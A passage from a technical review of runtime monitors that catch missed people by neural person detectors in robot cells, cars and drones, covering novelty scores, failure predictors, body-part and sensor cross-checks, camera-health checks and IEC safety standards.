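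Novelty scores can work much better on one network than on another that is almost equally accurate, however. Henriksson and colleagues extended their 2019 study of monitors attached to networks that classify small photographs. They trained four networks and saved each one at regular intervals, which gave them many slightly different versions. They then measured separation, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. Among versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, separation varied by as much as 10 points on one set of unfamiliar images and 20 on another. The training results did not indicate which version would be easier to monitor.

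Two of the three monitors rated images of random noise as more familiar than real photographs when attached to a network called VGG16. Their separation was only 0.06, while guessing would give 0.5. With a different network, all three monitors reached at least 0.95 on the same kind of noise. A novelty monitor would therefore need a new test after an update to its detector, even if the detector's accuracy is unchanged.

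### Results on road scenes

Most of the road measurements date from 2022 and 2023 and used networks that newer designs have since surpassed. The accuracy figures are outdated, but the measurements show how the scores behave when a network is used outside the place where it was trained.

*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2023) applied the Mahalanobis distance to semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class such as road, person or car. The method described each class by the network's outputs on correctly classified training pixels, much as Guérin and colleagues advise. The monitor then rejected any pixel whose output was too far from its predicted class.

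Segmentation avoids the problem of the empty list because a worker the network overlooks still has pixels that receive a label, perhaps "road" or "wall". Those pixels may lie unusually far from typical pixels of that class. Henriksson and colleagues averaged their results over 19 classes, using three networks trained on Cityscapes, and did not measure this for people.

In the table, overlap is the intersection over union between the predicted and true areas. Separation measures how well the distance distinguishes correctly predicted pixels from incorrectly predicted ones. The last column gives the share of pixels left after the monitor rejected enough to raise the overlap of the rest to 85%.

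| Test images | Overlap before rejection | Separation | Pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation images | 80–82% | 0.88–0.89 | 98–99% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 71–76% | 0.72–0.80 | 46–98% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 53–69% | 0.61–0.69 | 0.01–43% |
| BDD100K, United States and Israel | 42–57% | 0.54–0.73 | under 1% |

The distance worked best where the networks made the fewest errors. On BDD100K, where they made the most, it was often only slightly better than guessing, and reaching the target meant discarding almost the whole image. For one network, stricter rejection made the remaining pixels less accurate on several test sets. These are best-case figures, because Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 thresholds on every image, which a monitor in operation could not do. Differences in labelling explain part of the decline, particularly on A2D2, which divides some classes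 more finely.

The monitor of Hashemi and colleagues, which had a perfect score, flagged every KITTI image. These three networks, also trained on Cityscapes, lost only about 5 to 10 points of overlap on KITTI-360, which shows similar scenes from the same city. The networks and image collections differ, but a monitor that rejects all such images would probably reject many that a detector could handle.

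In a newer test, Chen and Wang (2025) used a driving simulator and YOLOv5s, a small and fast detector. Their master's thesis, *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*, was carried out at Chalmers University of Technology with Volvo Cars. Their monitor measures the Euclidean distance between the features that the detector already calculates and the training data. This adds little computing time, but the monitor shares the camera and features with the detector, so one fault can affect both the monitor and the detector.

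As Chen and Wang added more noise to the images, the distance rose and the overlap between the detections and the true objects fell. Training images had distances of about 180 to 200, images from other simulated towns 220 to 260, and unrelated photographs 260 to 280. They chose a threshold of 240 by looking at this distribution. That is the middle of the range for the other towns, so the monitor would reject some ordinary streets.

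Chen and Wang then tested the threshold on noisy images with distances between 235 and 245. Removing the flagged images raised the average overlap from 0.028 to 0.035, which they report as a 24.6% improvement, but both values are close to zero. The detector failed almost completely on the images that the monitor accepted, so the threshold was much too high for this kind of noise.

Research has also moved towards boundaries that fit the training data more closely. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Wu and colleagues that encloses a detector's training features in a set of boxes, which together can follow an irregular shape. The method performed well on road scenes with very little extra computing, but it aims to detect unfamiliar inputs, not missed people.

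### The SMIRK braking system

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency brake that exists only in a simulator. It pairs a YOLOv5s detector with an autoencoder. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents SMIRK with a complete safety case for its machine-learned part. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

First, radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds. The detector then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, the autoencoder compresses the image to 1,024 numbers, about 3% of the input, and rebuilds it. If the reconstruction error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the image as unfamiliar and does not brake.

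The novelty check cannot catch a missed pedestrian, because it runs only after the detector has reported a pedestrian. It is meant to prevent braking for cones, pyramids and other objects that the detector mistakes for people. Borg and colleagues regard needless braking as potentially fatal, since the driver has no chance to counteract it. A robot arm can usually stop safely, so it should respond to the same alarm by stopping rather than continuing.

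They tested the system twice, first on internal data and then on verification data that a separate team evaluated. The figures below are numbers of images with the pedestrian or object within 80 metres.

| Test | False detections | Missed pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Internal, detector alone | 444 | 173 |
| Internal, with novelty check | 13 | 193 |
| Verification, detector alone | 330 | 210 |
| Verification, with novelty check | 23 | 2,972 |

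On the internal data, the check removed nearly all false detections but added 20 misses. On the verification data, it removed 307 false detections and added 2,762 misses. Only about half of the original 330 false detections were pyramids. The others were mostly badly fitting boxes around children, for whom braking would have been right.

The training data contained three simulated adults in casual or business clothes. The verification data contained a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. In the detailed results, the construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses, or 92%. The detector had found him in all of those images, but the novelty check discarded the detections, presumably because he looked unlike the people in the training data.

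All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres, where they raised the miss rate from 0.18% to 3.2%. The requirement allowed 7%, so SMIRK passed. It also braked in all 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, four of them with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. But by design, once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, whatever later images show. One bad reconstruction could therefore prevent it from braking before a collision.

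In a robot cell, the designer could instead have the arm stop whenever an image is unfamiliar, whether or not the detector has found anybody. This would protect the construction worker, but the arm would also stop for every pyramid.

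## Monitors that predict or cross-check for missed people

A novelty detector catches a missed person only if the image is unusual. Engineers can also build monitors that target misses directly. They can train a second network to recognise images in which the person detector has missed somebody, or they can look for signs of a person that the detector's boxes do not account for, such as a leg, movement or an object in a laser scan.

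### Learning from the detector's past misses

Automated driving researchers call this kind of self-assessment introspection. *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman) describes it as continuous monitoring that detects a perception system's errors during operation. The paper groups methods by whether they rely on confidence values, predicted performance, inconsistencies or past experience.

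A failure predictor is a second network trained to predict whether the detector has missed a person in an image. Engineers first run the trained detector on labelled images that were not in its training data. They mark an image as unsafe if at least one person in it has no matching box, and as safe otherwise. The second network then learns to predict that mark, usually from the detector's internal features. It needs no labels in operation. An early version, in *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019), used the features of a traffic-sign detector to flag missed signs.

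The rule for marking images determines what the monitor learns. The usual rule gives an image the same mark whether the detector missed one person in a crowd of twelve or the only person present. For the robot cell, a designer could count only people in the inner and middle zones, so that the arm does not stop for somebody at the far wall.

The approach also needs many misses as training data. If a detector fails on one image in a thousand, 64,000 labelled images contain only 64 failures. Failure predictors therefore become harder to train as the detector improves, and published tests mostly use detectors that fail often.

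### Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction

The test closest to the robot cell used ordinary photographs of people. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) monitored a large version of the YOLOv8 detector. Their monitor compares two descriptions of the same image. One is YOLOv8's internal features at three scales, for small, medium and large objects. The other is a list of 768 numbers from DINO, a general-purpose vision network trained on unlabelled pictures.

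Trained layers turn each description into a vector of 64 numbers. If a is the vector from the detector's side and b the one from DINO, the safety score is the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training raises the score for images in which YOLOv8 found everybody and lowers it for images with a miss. The monitor flags an image if the score is below 0.843, which corresponds to an angle of more than about 32.5 degrees. Zimmermann and colleagues chose an angle because two random vectors of this length are nearly always close to perpendicular, so meaningless input should raise an alarm.

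The monitor was trained on photographs of people from COCO and tested on 2,693 others, which show 10,777 people. Its threshold was set to flag 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everybody. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in the full test set and 84.5% of those in the images that the monitor accepted. The monitor does not find any additional people, but the share rises because the flagged images contain most of the misses.

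The table compares this with monitors that flag unfamiliar images. Each figure is the percentage of people in the accepted images that YOLOv8 found. The last column averages six sets of unusual images: cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade figures, tattoos and bad weather.

| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Bad weather | Average of six unusual sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 66.1 | 29.1 |
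| Feature correlations (GRAM) | 65.4 | 67.8 | 29.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| Distance from the main feature directions (ViM) | 65.5 | 67.3 | 32.4 |
| Classifier on DINO alone, trained on misses | 69.1 | 65.2 | 30.0 |
| Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction | 84.5 | 71.4 | 34.2 |

On ordinary photographs, the three novelty monitors were only slightly better than guessing at separating images with a missed person from those without, scoring 0.53 to 0.54. Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction scored 0.93. This supports Guérin and colleagues' argument that novelty and error are different, at least for a detector working on familiar material.

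The comparison favours the new monitor because it learned from misses, while the novelty monitors learned only from safe images. The classifier that used DINO alone also learned from misses, but it reached only 69.1%. When Zimmermann and colleagues kept both descriptions but replaced the angle with an ordinary classifier, it reached 83.7%. The angle therefore adds less than one percentage point, and most of the benefit comes from learning from misses with both descriptions. They did not test a monitor trained on misses with YOLOv8's features alone, so it is unclear how much DINO contributes.

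The results on unusual images are much weaker. YOLOv8 found only 34.2% of the people in images the monitor had accepted as safe, compared with 29.1% without a monitor. Simple novelty monitors did better on sketches and handmade figures. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and new kinds of image, but its results contradict this for the new ones. The results also cast doubt on the idea that unfamiliar input will produce a large angle by default.

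In bad weather, which matters more for a workplace than tattoos do, the monitor cut the share of people missed in accepted images by 15.6%, compared with 56.6% on ordinary photographs. The threshold may be part of the problem. Zimmermann and colleagues left it unchanged to imitate a site without labelled images. Separation on the unusual sets was still 0.80, so a threshold chosen on site might work better.

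Two features of the test make it hard to apply the 84.5% to a robot cell. First, every test photograph contains at least one person, so the 5% false-alarm rate may not hold for an empty hall. Second, the monitor learned from photographs that YOLOv8 had also been trained on. A detector usually makes fewer errors on its own training images, and those errors may not be typical.

The two recall figures also give a rough estimate of monitor coverage, although a proper one needs the counts of misses and error bars. At least 67% of the missed people must have been in flagged images, since otherwise the accepted images would contain more detected people than YOLOv8 found in total. By the same arithmetic, at least 24% of all people were in flagged images, so a robot would stop often. The monitor has to run DINO as well as the detector, and Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the delay.

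### Failure predictors on road scenes

Results from driving data are less encouraging. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors CenterPoint, a detector that finds road users in laser scans. It tracks how the detector's internal activity changes over several scans, because a person often disappears gradually, for example behind a parked van. Most failure predictors assess each scan separately.

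For each channel of a network layer, TRIM calculates the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version uses two early layers, which gives 1,920 numbers per scan. A small network takes the numbers from four successive scans, covering 1.5 seconds, and estimates the chance that CenterPoint has missed something in the latest one. The small network runs in 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

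A scan counted as an error if any road user up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side had no matching detection within 3 metres. Of the 6,019 test scans, 918 were errors. Road users included cars, lorries and bicycles as well as pedestrians, so the results do not show how well TRIM works for people alone.

Using four scans instead of one raised separation from 0.686 to 0.704. The more useful figures are the false alarms at each level of detection:

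| Share of error scans that raise an alarm | Share of error-free scans that raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | over 90% |

At the 80% setting, TRIM would correctly flag about 730 scans in this test and wrongly flag about 2,560. Yatbaz and colleagues describe it as a lightweight supplementary signal and advise against using it as a safety mechanism on its own.

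Confidence also worked badly for this purpose in their test. They raised an alarm when CenterPoint's highest score was low, and separation was 0.436, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because the detector misses objects mostly in crowded scenes, where at least one of the many objects usually gets a high score.

Retraining the same monitor can change its performance considerably. At a fixed threshold, three trained copies that differed only in their random starting point caught 66% of the errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. A manufacturer would therefore have to test the trained copy it ships.

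Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, trained a monitor on combined features from several layers of a camera-based detector, using images held back from the detector's training. On two sets of street scenes and with two detectors, the monitor failed to flag between 3% and 21% of the images in which the detector had missed a vehicle or a person.

The 3% figure is limited evidence of the monitor's quality, because separation in that test was only 0.72 and Keser and Knoll do not report how often the monitor raised false alarms. A monitor that flagged every image would overlook 0%. Their monitor relied most on the second of the detector's four layers for one set of street scenes and on the third for the other, while TRIM worked best with early layers. A designer therefore cannot simply copy the choice of layer from a published test.

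### Looking for body parts

A cross-check needs separate evidence that somebody is there, but it does not have to learn what a miss looks like. For example, if a box hides most of a worker, the person detector may return nothing while a body-part detector still finds a foot and a hand.

*Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this at the Fraunhofer institute in Munich that built the robot cell. The part detector looks for eight body parts: head, torso, upper arm, lower arm, hand, upper leg, lower leg and foot. The monitor computes how much of each part's box lies inside a person box. If no person box covers enough of a hand's box, the monitor treats the hand as belonging to someone the person detector has missed.

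They compared three arrangements, each with three detector designs. In the first, another person detector checks the main one. In the second, a separate part detector checks it. In the third, a single network learns to detect both people and parts, and the monitor compares its two kinds of output. The figures below come from 11,691 COCO images, and the false-alarm rates were calculated from their counts.

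| Check | Images with a miss that raise an alarm | Images without a miss that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Second person detector | 3–20% | 0.3–1.3% |
| Separate part detector | 40–44% | 3–6% |
| One detector for people and parts | 45–52% | 3–6% |

The second person detector caught very few of the people the first one missed. It was trained separately but on the same kind of labels, and it mostly overlooked the same people. Gottschalk and colleagues measured the same correlation between errors in image classifiers. However, each arrangement ran at only one setting. A lower threshold for the second detector would have caught more misses but also raised more false alarms.

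Cross-checking person detections against body-part detections helped much more than adding another copy of the person detector. It helped even when one network produced both outputs, although they then share most of their features. About half of the images with a missed person still raised no alarm.

The reduction in missed people "by factors of up to 9" in the paper's abstract compares two monitors, not the misses with and without a monitor. With one detector design, the part detector flagged 1,768 missed people and reported 689 body parts where there was nobody, a difference of 1,079. The second person detector flagged 138 missed people and made 19 false reports, a difference of 119. The first difference is nine times the second. The original detector missed the same number of people in both cases.

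Detecting body parts should help with occlusion and unusual postures, two of the three main causes that Kurzidem and colleagues found. It will probably help less with a fire protection suit, which also changes the appearance of arms and legs. The overlap rule can also fail when people stand close together. If a missed worker is directly behind a detected one, the missed worker's arm may lie inside the detected worker's box, and the monitor then attributes the arm to the detected worker.

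### Movement and consistency over time

With a fixed camera, a simple program can find moving objects without learning what a person looks like. It compares each image with a stored image of the empty scene, or with the preceding images, and marks the regions that have changed. Kurzidem and colleagues proposed such a motion detector as a fallback for people in unusual postures.

A motion-based cross-check would raise an alarm for any moving region that no detector box accounts for. The designer has to exclude the area where the robot arm moves, and changes in lighting can cause false alarms. Carts don't trigger the alarm if the detector puts a box labelled "cart" around them, but this means the check also misses a worker whom the detector has mislabelled as a cart.

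Other checks compare the detector's results over time. For example, a person who was two metres from the arm a moment ago cannot vanish. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents FAME, a framework for building monitors from such expectations. Engineers write a rule in a formal language for how measured values may change over time, and a tool generates the monitor from it. In the paper's test, the monitor used less than 0.1% as much computing time as the detector.

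Their rule applies to any object that the detector classifies as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead of a car. While the object stays in that area, the detector's confidence must be above 0.8 in at least 90% of the images. In a sequence of 20 images, it may fall below 0.8 in only two.

The monitor's rule was tested in a driving simulator with the YOLOv4 detector. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. In another 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. In one scenario, a low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the detector lost a previously detected pedestrian for 12 images. In another, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian, and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three images.

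The figure of 29 out of 31 is easier to reach than it seems, because Yang and Wang counted a failure when the detector's output broke the same safety rule that the monitor checks. In the mailbox case, the detector never completely lost the pedestrian, so this was not an ordinary miss. The rule also does not apply to pedestrians the detector never finds.

In the two failures that the monitor did not catch, the detector had given the pedestrian another label, such as "statue", with high confidence. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that a pedestrian must never have the label "statue". But their formula requires knowing whether the object is a pedestrian, and no monitor has that information during operation. The rule can be useful in a simulator, where the true label is available, but a robot cell would need a second source of evidence to apply it.

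Yang and Wang also argue that such a monitor can provide the diagnostic coverage that ISO 26262 requires of a safety mechanism. But the initial rule did not cover wrong labels, so here too the coverage would depend on which faults are listed.

In crowded scenes, consistency checks can have no earlier detection to work with. *GateTrace* (2026) analyses systems that follow people through video and record who crosses a gate. One system missed 65 or 66 crossings by people who were hard to see. For 20 of these, there was no box within a second of the crossing that the analysis could link to the person. Some of those people may have had badly placed boxes rather than none, but a monitor that waits for a track to break would have had little information to use.

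### Comparing sensors

A second sensor can provide evidence of a person the detector has never reported. A laser scanner measures distance, so a brown coat in front of a brown pallet does not hide a person from it as it might from a camera.

*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) compares the objects reported by a camera system with those reported by a laser system. It considers only a safety zone around the vehicle, which is recalculated from the vehicle's speed and steering. The monitor raises an alarm if the two lists disagree inside the zone by more than a set tolerance. The inner zone of a robot cell could serve the same purpose. Aslam and colleagues tried the method on a model car in selected laboratory scenarios and did not measure what share of errors it caught.

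*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) extends the idea to a whole perception system. Its model, called a diagnostic graph, links each possible fault, such as "the camera system has missed an object", to every test that the fault could affect. An algorithm then uses the pattern of passed and failed tests to work out which part of the system is wrong.

They applied it to Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, in ten kinds of simulated traffic scene. Apollo has separate detectors for camera, laser and radar, and a fourth component that merges their results. For each of the six pairs among these four, Antonante and colleagues ran three tests, which makes 18:

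- The count test fails if the two components report different numbers of objects in the area that both cover.
- The position test pairs up the objects and fails if any pair is at least 2.5 metres apart.
- The label test fails if two paired objects have different labels.

Suppose the camera misses one worker and the laser system misses another. Each reports one person, so the count test passes. The position test fails if the two workers are at least 2.5 metres apart, but in a small cell they may be closer. A robot cell would need a much smaller tolerance, and both sensors would have to be accurate enough to meet it without constant false alarms.

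Most of the algorithms detected more than 80% of the moments when something was wrong, and more than 90% of their alarms were correct. The faults included misses, wrong positions and detections of objects that were not there. Identifying the failed component was harder, but this is unnecessary for a robot that only has to stop. Raising an alarm when any test failed was right in 89% of cases for detecting that something was wrong, compared with 77% for the algorithm that was best at locating faults, which sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm.

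Antonante and colleagues also calculated how many simultaneous faults their graph can locate with certainty. It can locate five if every test fails whenever one of its components is wrong. The number drops to three if a test may pass when both components are wrong in the same way, and to zero if a test may pass whenever anything is wrong. They describe this last kind of test as the easiest to build in practice, so the guarantee depends on tests that few designers can provide. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), a forerunner of this work, identified the main difficulty, which is that several components can be wrong and still agree.

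An additional scenario with a deer shows the problem. As the simulated car approaches, the radar detects the deer but the camera does not, so the monitor raises an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needs only 1.4 seconds to stop. A little later, the deer is too close to be in the radar's field of view, and the camera and the laser system both miss it. Their lists agree, so the alarm stops while the deer is still on the road. The alarm returns when the deer comes back into the radar's view.

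A robot that restarted as soon as the alarm ended would move during that gap. The designer can prevent this by keeping the arm stopped until somebody has checked the cell or the monitor has followed the object out of the area. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman point out more generally that checks for inconsistency depend on having enough correct results to reveal the wrong ones.

### What each monitor needs

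The monitors differ in the data and equipment they require, and each has a typical person it is likely to overlook.

| Monitor | What it needs | Person it is likely to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Failure predictor | Many labelled misses by this detector | Somebody missed under conditions absent from those examples |
| Body-part check | Images with labelled body parts, and usually a second network | Somebody in a bulky suit or directly behind a detected person |
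| Motion check | A fixed camera and a moving person | Somebody who is motionless, or whom the detector has labelled as a cart |
| Consistency over time | An earlier detection of the same person | Somebody the detector has never found |
| Sensor comparison | A second sensor that covers the same area | Somebody whom both sensors miss |

Monitors trained on labelled misses take the most work to maintain over a product's lifetime. The labels describe the errors of one version of one detector, so a new version needs new labels and a new monitor. Labels for body parts remain valid when the detector changes, although the detector and monitor still have to pass their tests together again. Motion and consistency checks are easy to add because they need no training data, but somebody has to choose their rules and tolerances for the site.

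A second sensor costs more and must be aligned exactly with the first, but it is the only option in the table that can provide evidence of a person when the camera image contains none. The other four cannot detect a worker who is completely hidden from the camera by a pallet.

Because monitors have different gaps, a designer may want several, but their published figures cannot simply be added together. Two monitors that each catch half of the misses could together catch anywhere from 50% to 100%, depending on how many of the same misses both catch. Only testing both on the same set of misses can show their combined coverage.

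## Image-quality, sensor-health and operating-condition checks

Most of the monitors described so far need a usable image. If a film of oil covers the lens, a body-part detector may find as little as the person detector does, and neither output shows why. Other checks test the camera itself or the detector's operating conditions, and are much more like the hardware self-tests that already count towards diagnostic coverage (DC).

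### Camera faults and their checks

| Fault | Check | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Covered or dirty lens | Reference marks | Software looks for painted marks in the scene and raises an alarm if one fades or vanishes |
| Poor focus | Sharpness measure | Software counts abrupt changes in brightness, which blur smooths out |
| Shifted mounting | Reference marks | Software compares the position of each mark in the image with a stored position |
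| Wrong exposure | Brightness histogram | Software counts the pixels at each grey level and looks for a pile-up at black or white |
| Frozen image | Frame counter | Each image carries a number that has to increase |
| Late image | Timestamp | The computer compares the time of capture with its own clock |
| Dead or stuck pixels | Test pattern | The sensor outputs a known dark or bright pattern, and pixels with the wrong value are faulty |
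| Corrupted memory | Checksum | The computer recalculates a number from the stored data and compares it with the original |

Checking frame numbers misses a frozen sensor if the electronics behind it keep numbering, because the same old image then arrives with new numbers. Software can instead look for exact repeats, since sensor noise makes any two real images differ slightly, even in an empty hall. A small lamp that blinks on command in a corner of the view can also expose a frozen image, and it tests the whole path from the lens to the computer.

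If a camera mounted 5 metres above the floor tilts by 1 degree, the zone boundaries directly below it move by about 9 centimetres. Reference marks on the floor can reveal the shift, but a worker standing on a mark hides it and also triggers the alarm.

Comparing images from two cameras that cover the same area can reveal dirt on one camera or a shift in its position, but not smoke or failed lighting, which affect both cameras.

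### Why diagnostic coverage fits electronic faults

The IEC 61496 series covers equipment that senses people without contact, including light barriers and safety cameras. In part 4-2, a technical specification for devices with a single camera, IEC (2022) lists the image-sensor faults that a manufacturer must consider:

- The sensor reads the wrong line or column of pixels.
- Signals leak between lines, columns or pixels.
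- The image is static.
- A pixel is stuck at a high or low value.
- The sensor's register settings change.
- The analogue-to-digital converter or the data pre-processing fails.

The specification permits no exclusions from this list, so a manufacturer cannot leave out frozen images by arguing that they are rare.

Engineers can inject these faults with a test program that resends an old image, holds a pixel at white or overwrites a register, and then records whether and how quickly the device switches off its outputs. The result does not depend on who is in the hall or what they are wearing.

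The DC formula also needs the rate of each fault. For electronics, engineers can usually estimate these rates from component data.

Faults also have to be considered together with difficult conditions. A slight loss of sensitivity might be harmless in good light but hide an arm that barely stands out from the background. Under part 4-2, the device must respond to that combination as it would to a single fault.

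Dirt fits the DC formula less well. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508-2 puts environmental stress under systematic capability, separate from the measures for hardware integrity. How quickly a lens gets dirty depends on the hall, so a designer cannot find that rate in a component data sheet.

### Time limits in the machinery standards

Part 4-2 specifies how the device must respond to dirt and difficult light instead of setting a coverage percentage. The camera views a known pattern on the background, and the device switches off its outputs when something hides enough of the pattern. This check works on the same principle as the reference marks, so it detects both people and some camera faults.

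| Condition | Required response |
|---|---|
| Dirt causes a complete loss of detection | Outputs off within the normal response time |
| Dirt weakens detection | Outputs off within 5 seconds |
| Covering the lens or moving the pattern would cause a dangerous failure | Stop signal within 5 seconds, lasting until somebody removes the cause |
| Ageing or drift reduces detection below the stated level | Detection within 5 seconds, then lock-out |
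| Light on the pattern is between 100 and 1,500 lux | Normal operation |
| Light is outside that range | No dangerous failure |

A worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 8 metres in 5 seconds. The 5-second limit therefore protects people only if the lens becomes dirty or covered well before they approach.

IEC requires testers to illuminate the pattern with as little as 50 lux and to increase the light by as much as 3,000 lux. They also shine a laser pointer into the lens. For dirt, the specification instead requires an analysis to choose suitable tests, with a note that specific procedures will be developed. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the dirt requirement with rather different evidence.

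The test uses objects instead of people. For whole-body detection, the object is a sphere up to 200 millimetres across, and the surfaces to consider include black, white and retroreflective ones. This suits a device that must react to anything large enough to hide the pattern, but it would be a poor test of a neural network trained to recognise people.

Part 4-3 (IEC, 2022) covers stereo cameras, which calculate distances from two viewpoints. It explicitly leaves out requirements for complex classification of the detected object, but a detector that stops the robot arm for people and not for carts needs that kind of classification.

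Where part 4-3 lacks a necessary provision, it refers designers to IEC TS 62998-1 (IEC, 2019), a general specification for sensors that protect people. The specification sets limits on the loss of detection caused by environmental influences. According to IEC (2019), the environmental influences and tests cover both indoor and outdoor use. The specification also distinguishes a signal that starts the reaction to a fault from confidence information, which the sensor supplies along with its measurements or decisions. A robot could use the confidence information to slow down when a measurement becomes less certain.

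A later part, IEC TS 62998-3, gives guidance on algorithms, including those that classify objects, and defines terms such as "machine learning model". The series emphasizes systematic capabilities and leaves other aspects of functional safety to standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 (IEC, 2023, introduction). The specification is therefore relevant to a learned detector, but it does not provide DC values for one.

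### A safety camera on the market

SICK documents these checks in the 2024 operating instructions for its *safeVisionary2* camera. The camera sends out infrared light pulses and calculates distances from the time they take to return. If an object enters the configured protective field, the camera switches off the safety outputs without needing to recognise the object as a person.

The camera's front screens can be up to 20% dirty without reducing detection, provided the dirt is uniform. A flashing yellow light warns the operator to clean them. If they become heavily contaminated, the light flashes red and the camera switches off all its safety outputs. The camera also warns of high temperature and of objects too close to the lens. If several warnings together last longer than one second, it reports a fault.

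In a fixed installation, the camera can also compare the scene with a stored background. If the comparison reveals contamination, a person or an open door, the camera switches off its outputs. It tests the outputs by switching each one off for at most 300 microseconds and checking that the voltage disappears. The machine's controller has to ignore these short pulses.

When a safety output switches off, the camera stores data from ten images and assigns a probable cause. It distinguishes "object" from "invalid measurement", which includes bad exposure, dust, reflectors and welding sparks. The owner of a robot cell could use this log to see whether false stops come from dirt or from people walking too close.

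SICK gives the camera's dangerous failure rate as 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one dangerous failure in 143 years of continuous running. That rate is within the range for PL d, but the camera is rated only PL c because the level also depends on other requirements. The manual also makes the owner responsible for keeping direct sunlight out of the detection zone, cleaning the front screens and preventing people from crawling under the protective field, since the camera cannot enforce these conditions.

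The rating is possible partly because the camera has a simple task, which is to detect any object at a measured distance in the protective field. It would stop the arm for a cart as well as for a crouching worker, and the designers of the Munich cell wanted to avoid stopping for both.

### The DLR flight tests

An operating-condition monitor checks whether a detector is working within the limits its developers set, known as the operational design domain. Torens, Jünger and colleagues at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, built such a monitor for air taxis (*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, 2025). Their detector, a small YOLOv7 network, detects people on the landing pad.

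| Sub-monitor | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 20–50 m | People look smaller from higher up |
| Speed | Up to 10 m/s | Fast flight can blur the image |
| Camera angle | Within 10° of straight down | A tilt changes how a person looks |
| Position | Four overlapping areas on an airfield | Other places have unfamiliar backgrounds |
| Brightness | Set from training images | Extreme values suggest bad exposure |
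| Colour saturation | Set from training images | Haze weakens colours |
| Entropy | Set from training images | Low contrast reduces it |
| Edges | Set from training images | Blur reduces them |

The first four sub-monitors use flight data, so a dirty lens cannot disable them. The monitor finds the height, for example, by subtracting the ground level on a terrain map from the satellite-derived altitude. Torens and colleagues chose the flight limits partly by engineering judgement. For the image properties, they propose both fixed limits and novelty scores that compare each image with the training data.

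The monitor uses the same entropy formula as for class scores, but applies it to the share of pixels at each of the 256 grey levels and uses base-2 logarithms. It then divides the result by 8, the maximum. An image that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1, or 0.125 after division. An image that uses all the grey levels equally has an entropy of 8, or 1 after division.

The monitor measures edges with a Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours. Along a single row of pixels, the filter adds the two neighbours and subtracts twice the middle value. For the values 50, 50 and 150, this gives 100. If blur spreads the step from 50 to 150 over ten pixels, the values rise by only 10 per pixel and the result is never more than 10. The monitor counts pixels with a filtered value of 25 or more as edges, so it counts only the sharp step.

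A switch treats the detections as trustworthy only if every monitor reports normal conditions. Otherwise the system warns the pilot. In the tests, the monitor was not connected to the autopilot and lacked the independent hardware that certification would require.

In October 2022, the team made twelve flights with a six-rotor drone, eleven of them over mannequins, and recorded 6,993 images. They labelled a random sample of 587 images, which contained 684 objects. The detector found 51% of these objects, and 74% of its detections were correct. Within the limits for height, speed and angle, it found 87% of the objects, and 96% of its detections were correct.

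These figures imply that at least 83% of the missed mannequins were in images outside the limits. This monitor coverage is high, but six of the twelve flights were deliberately flown outside a limit, and at least 40% of all the mannequins were in images the monitor would reject. On a flight that stays within the limits, these checks would raise no alarm, so their coverage would be zero. The detector would still miss about 13% of people on such a flight, if they resemble the mannequins.

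For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, so none of them would have revealed the blur. The edge value never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it. A threshold of 0.05 would have flagged every taped image and no others.

This perfect result comes from one thick covering on one airfield, and Torens and colleagues conclude only that such detection might be feasible. A thin layer of dust could produce values between the two groups. Torens and colleagues do not report how many mannequins the detector missed through the tape, so readers cannot calculate what share of blur-related misses the check would catch. In a factory, the edge value would change when a cart full of parts arrived or left, so the designer would have to set the threshold for each camera position.

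### Good images with missed people

A detector may miss a crouching worker even when the light is good, the camera is clean and well focused, the frame counter advances and every checksum is correct. Sensor checks do not help in this case. The main causes of missed detections that Kurzidem and colleagues found, such as carried boxes and unusual postures, can all occur in images like this.

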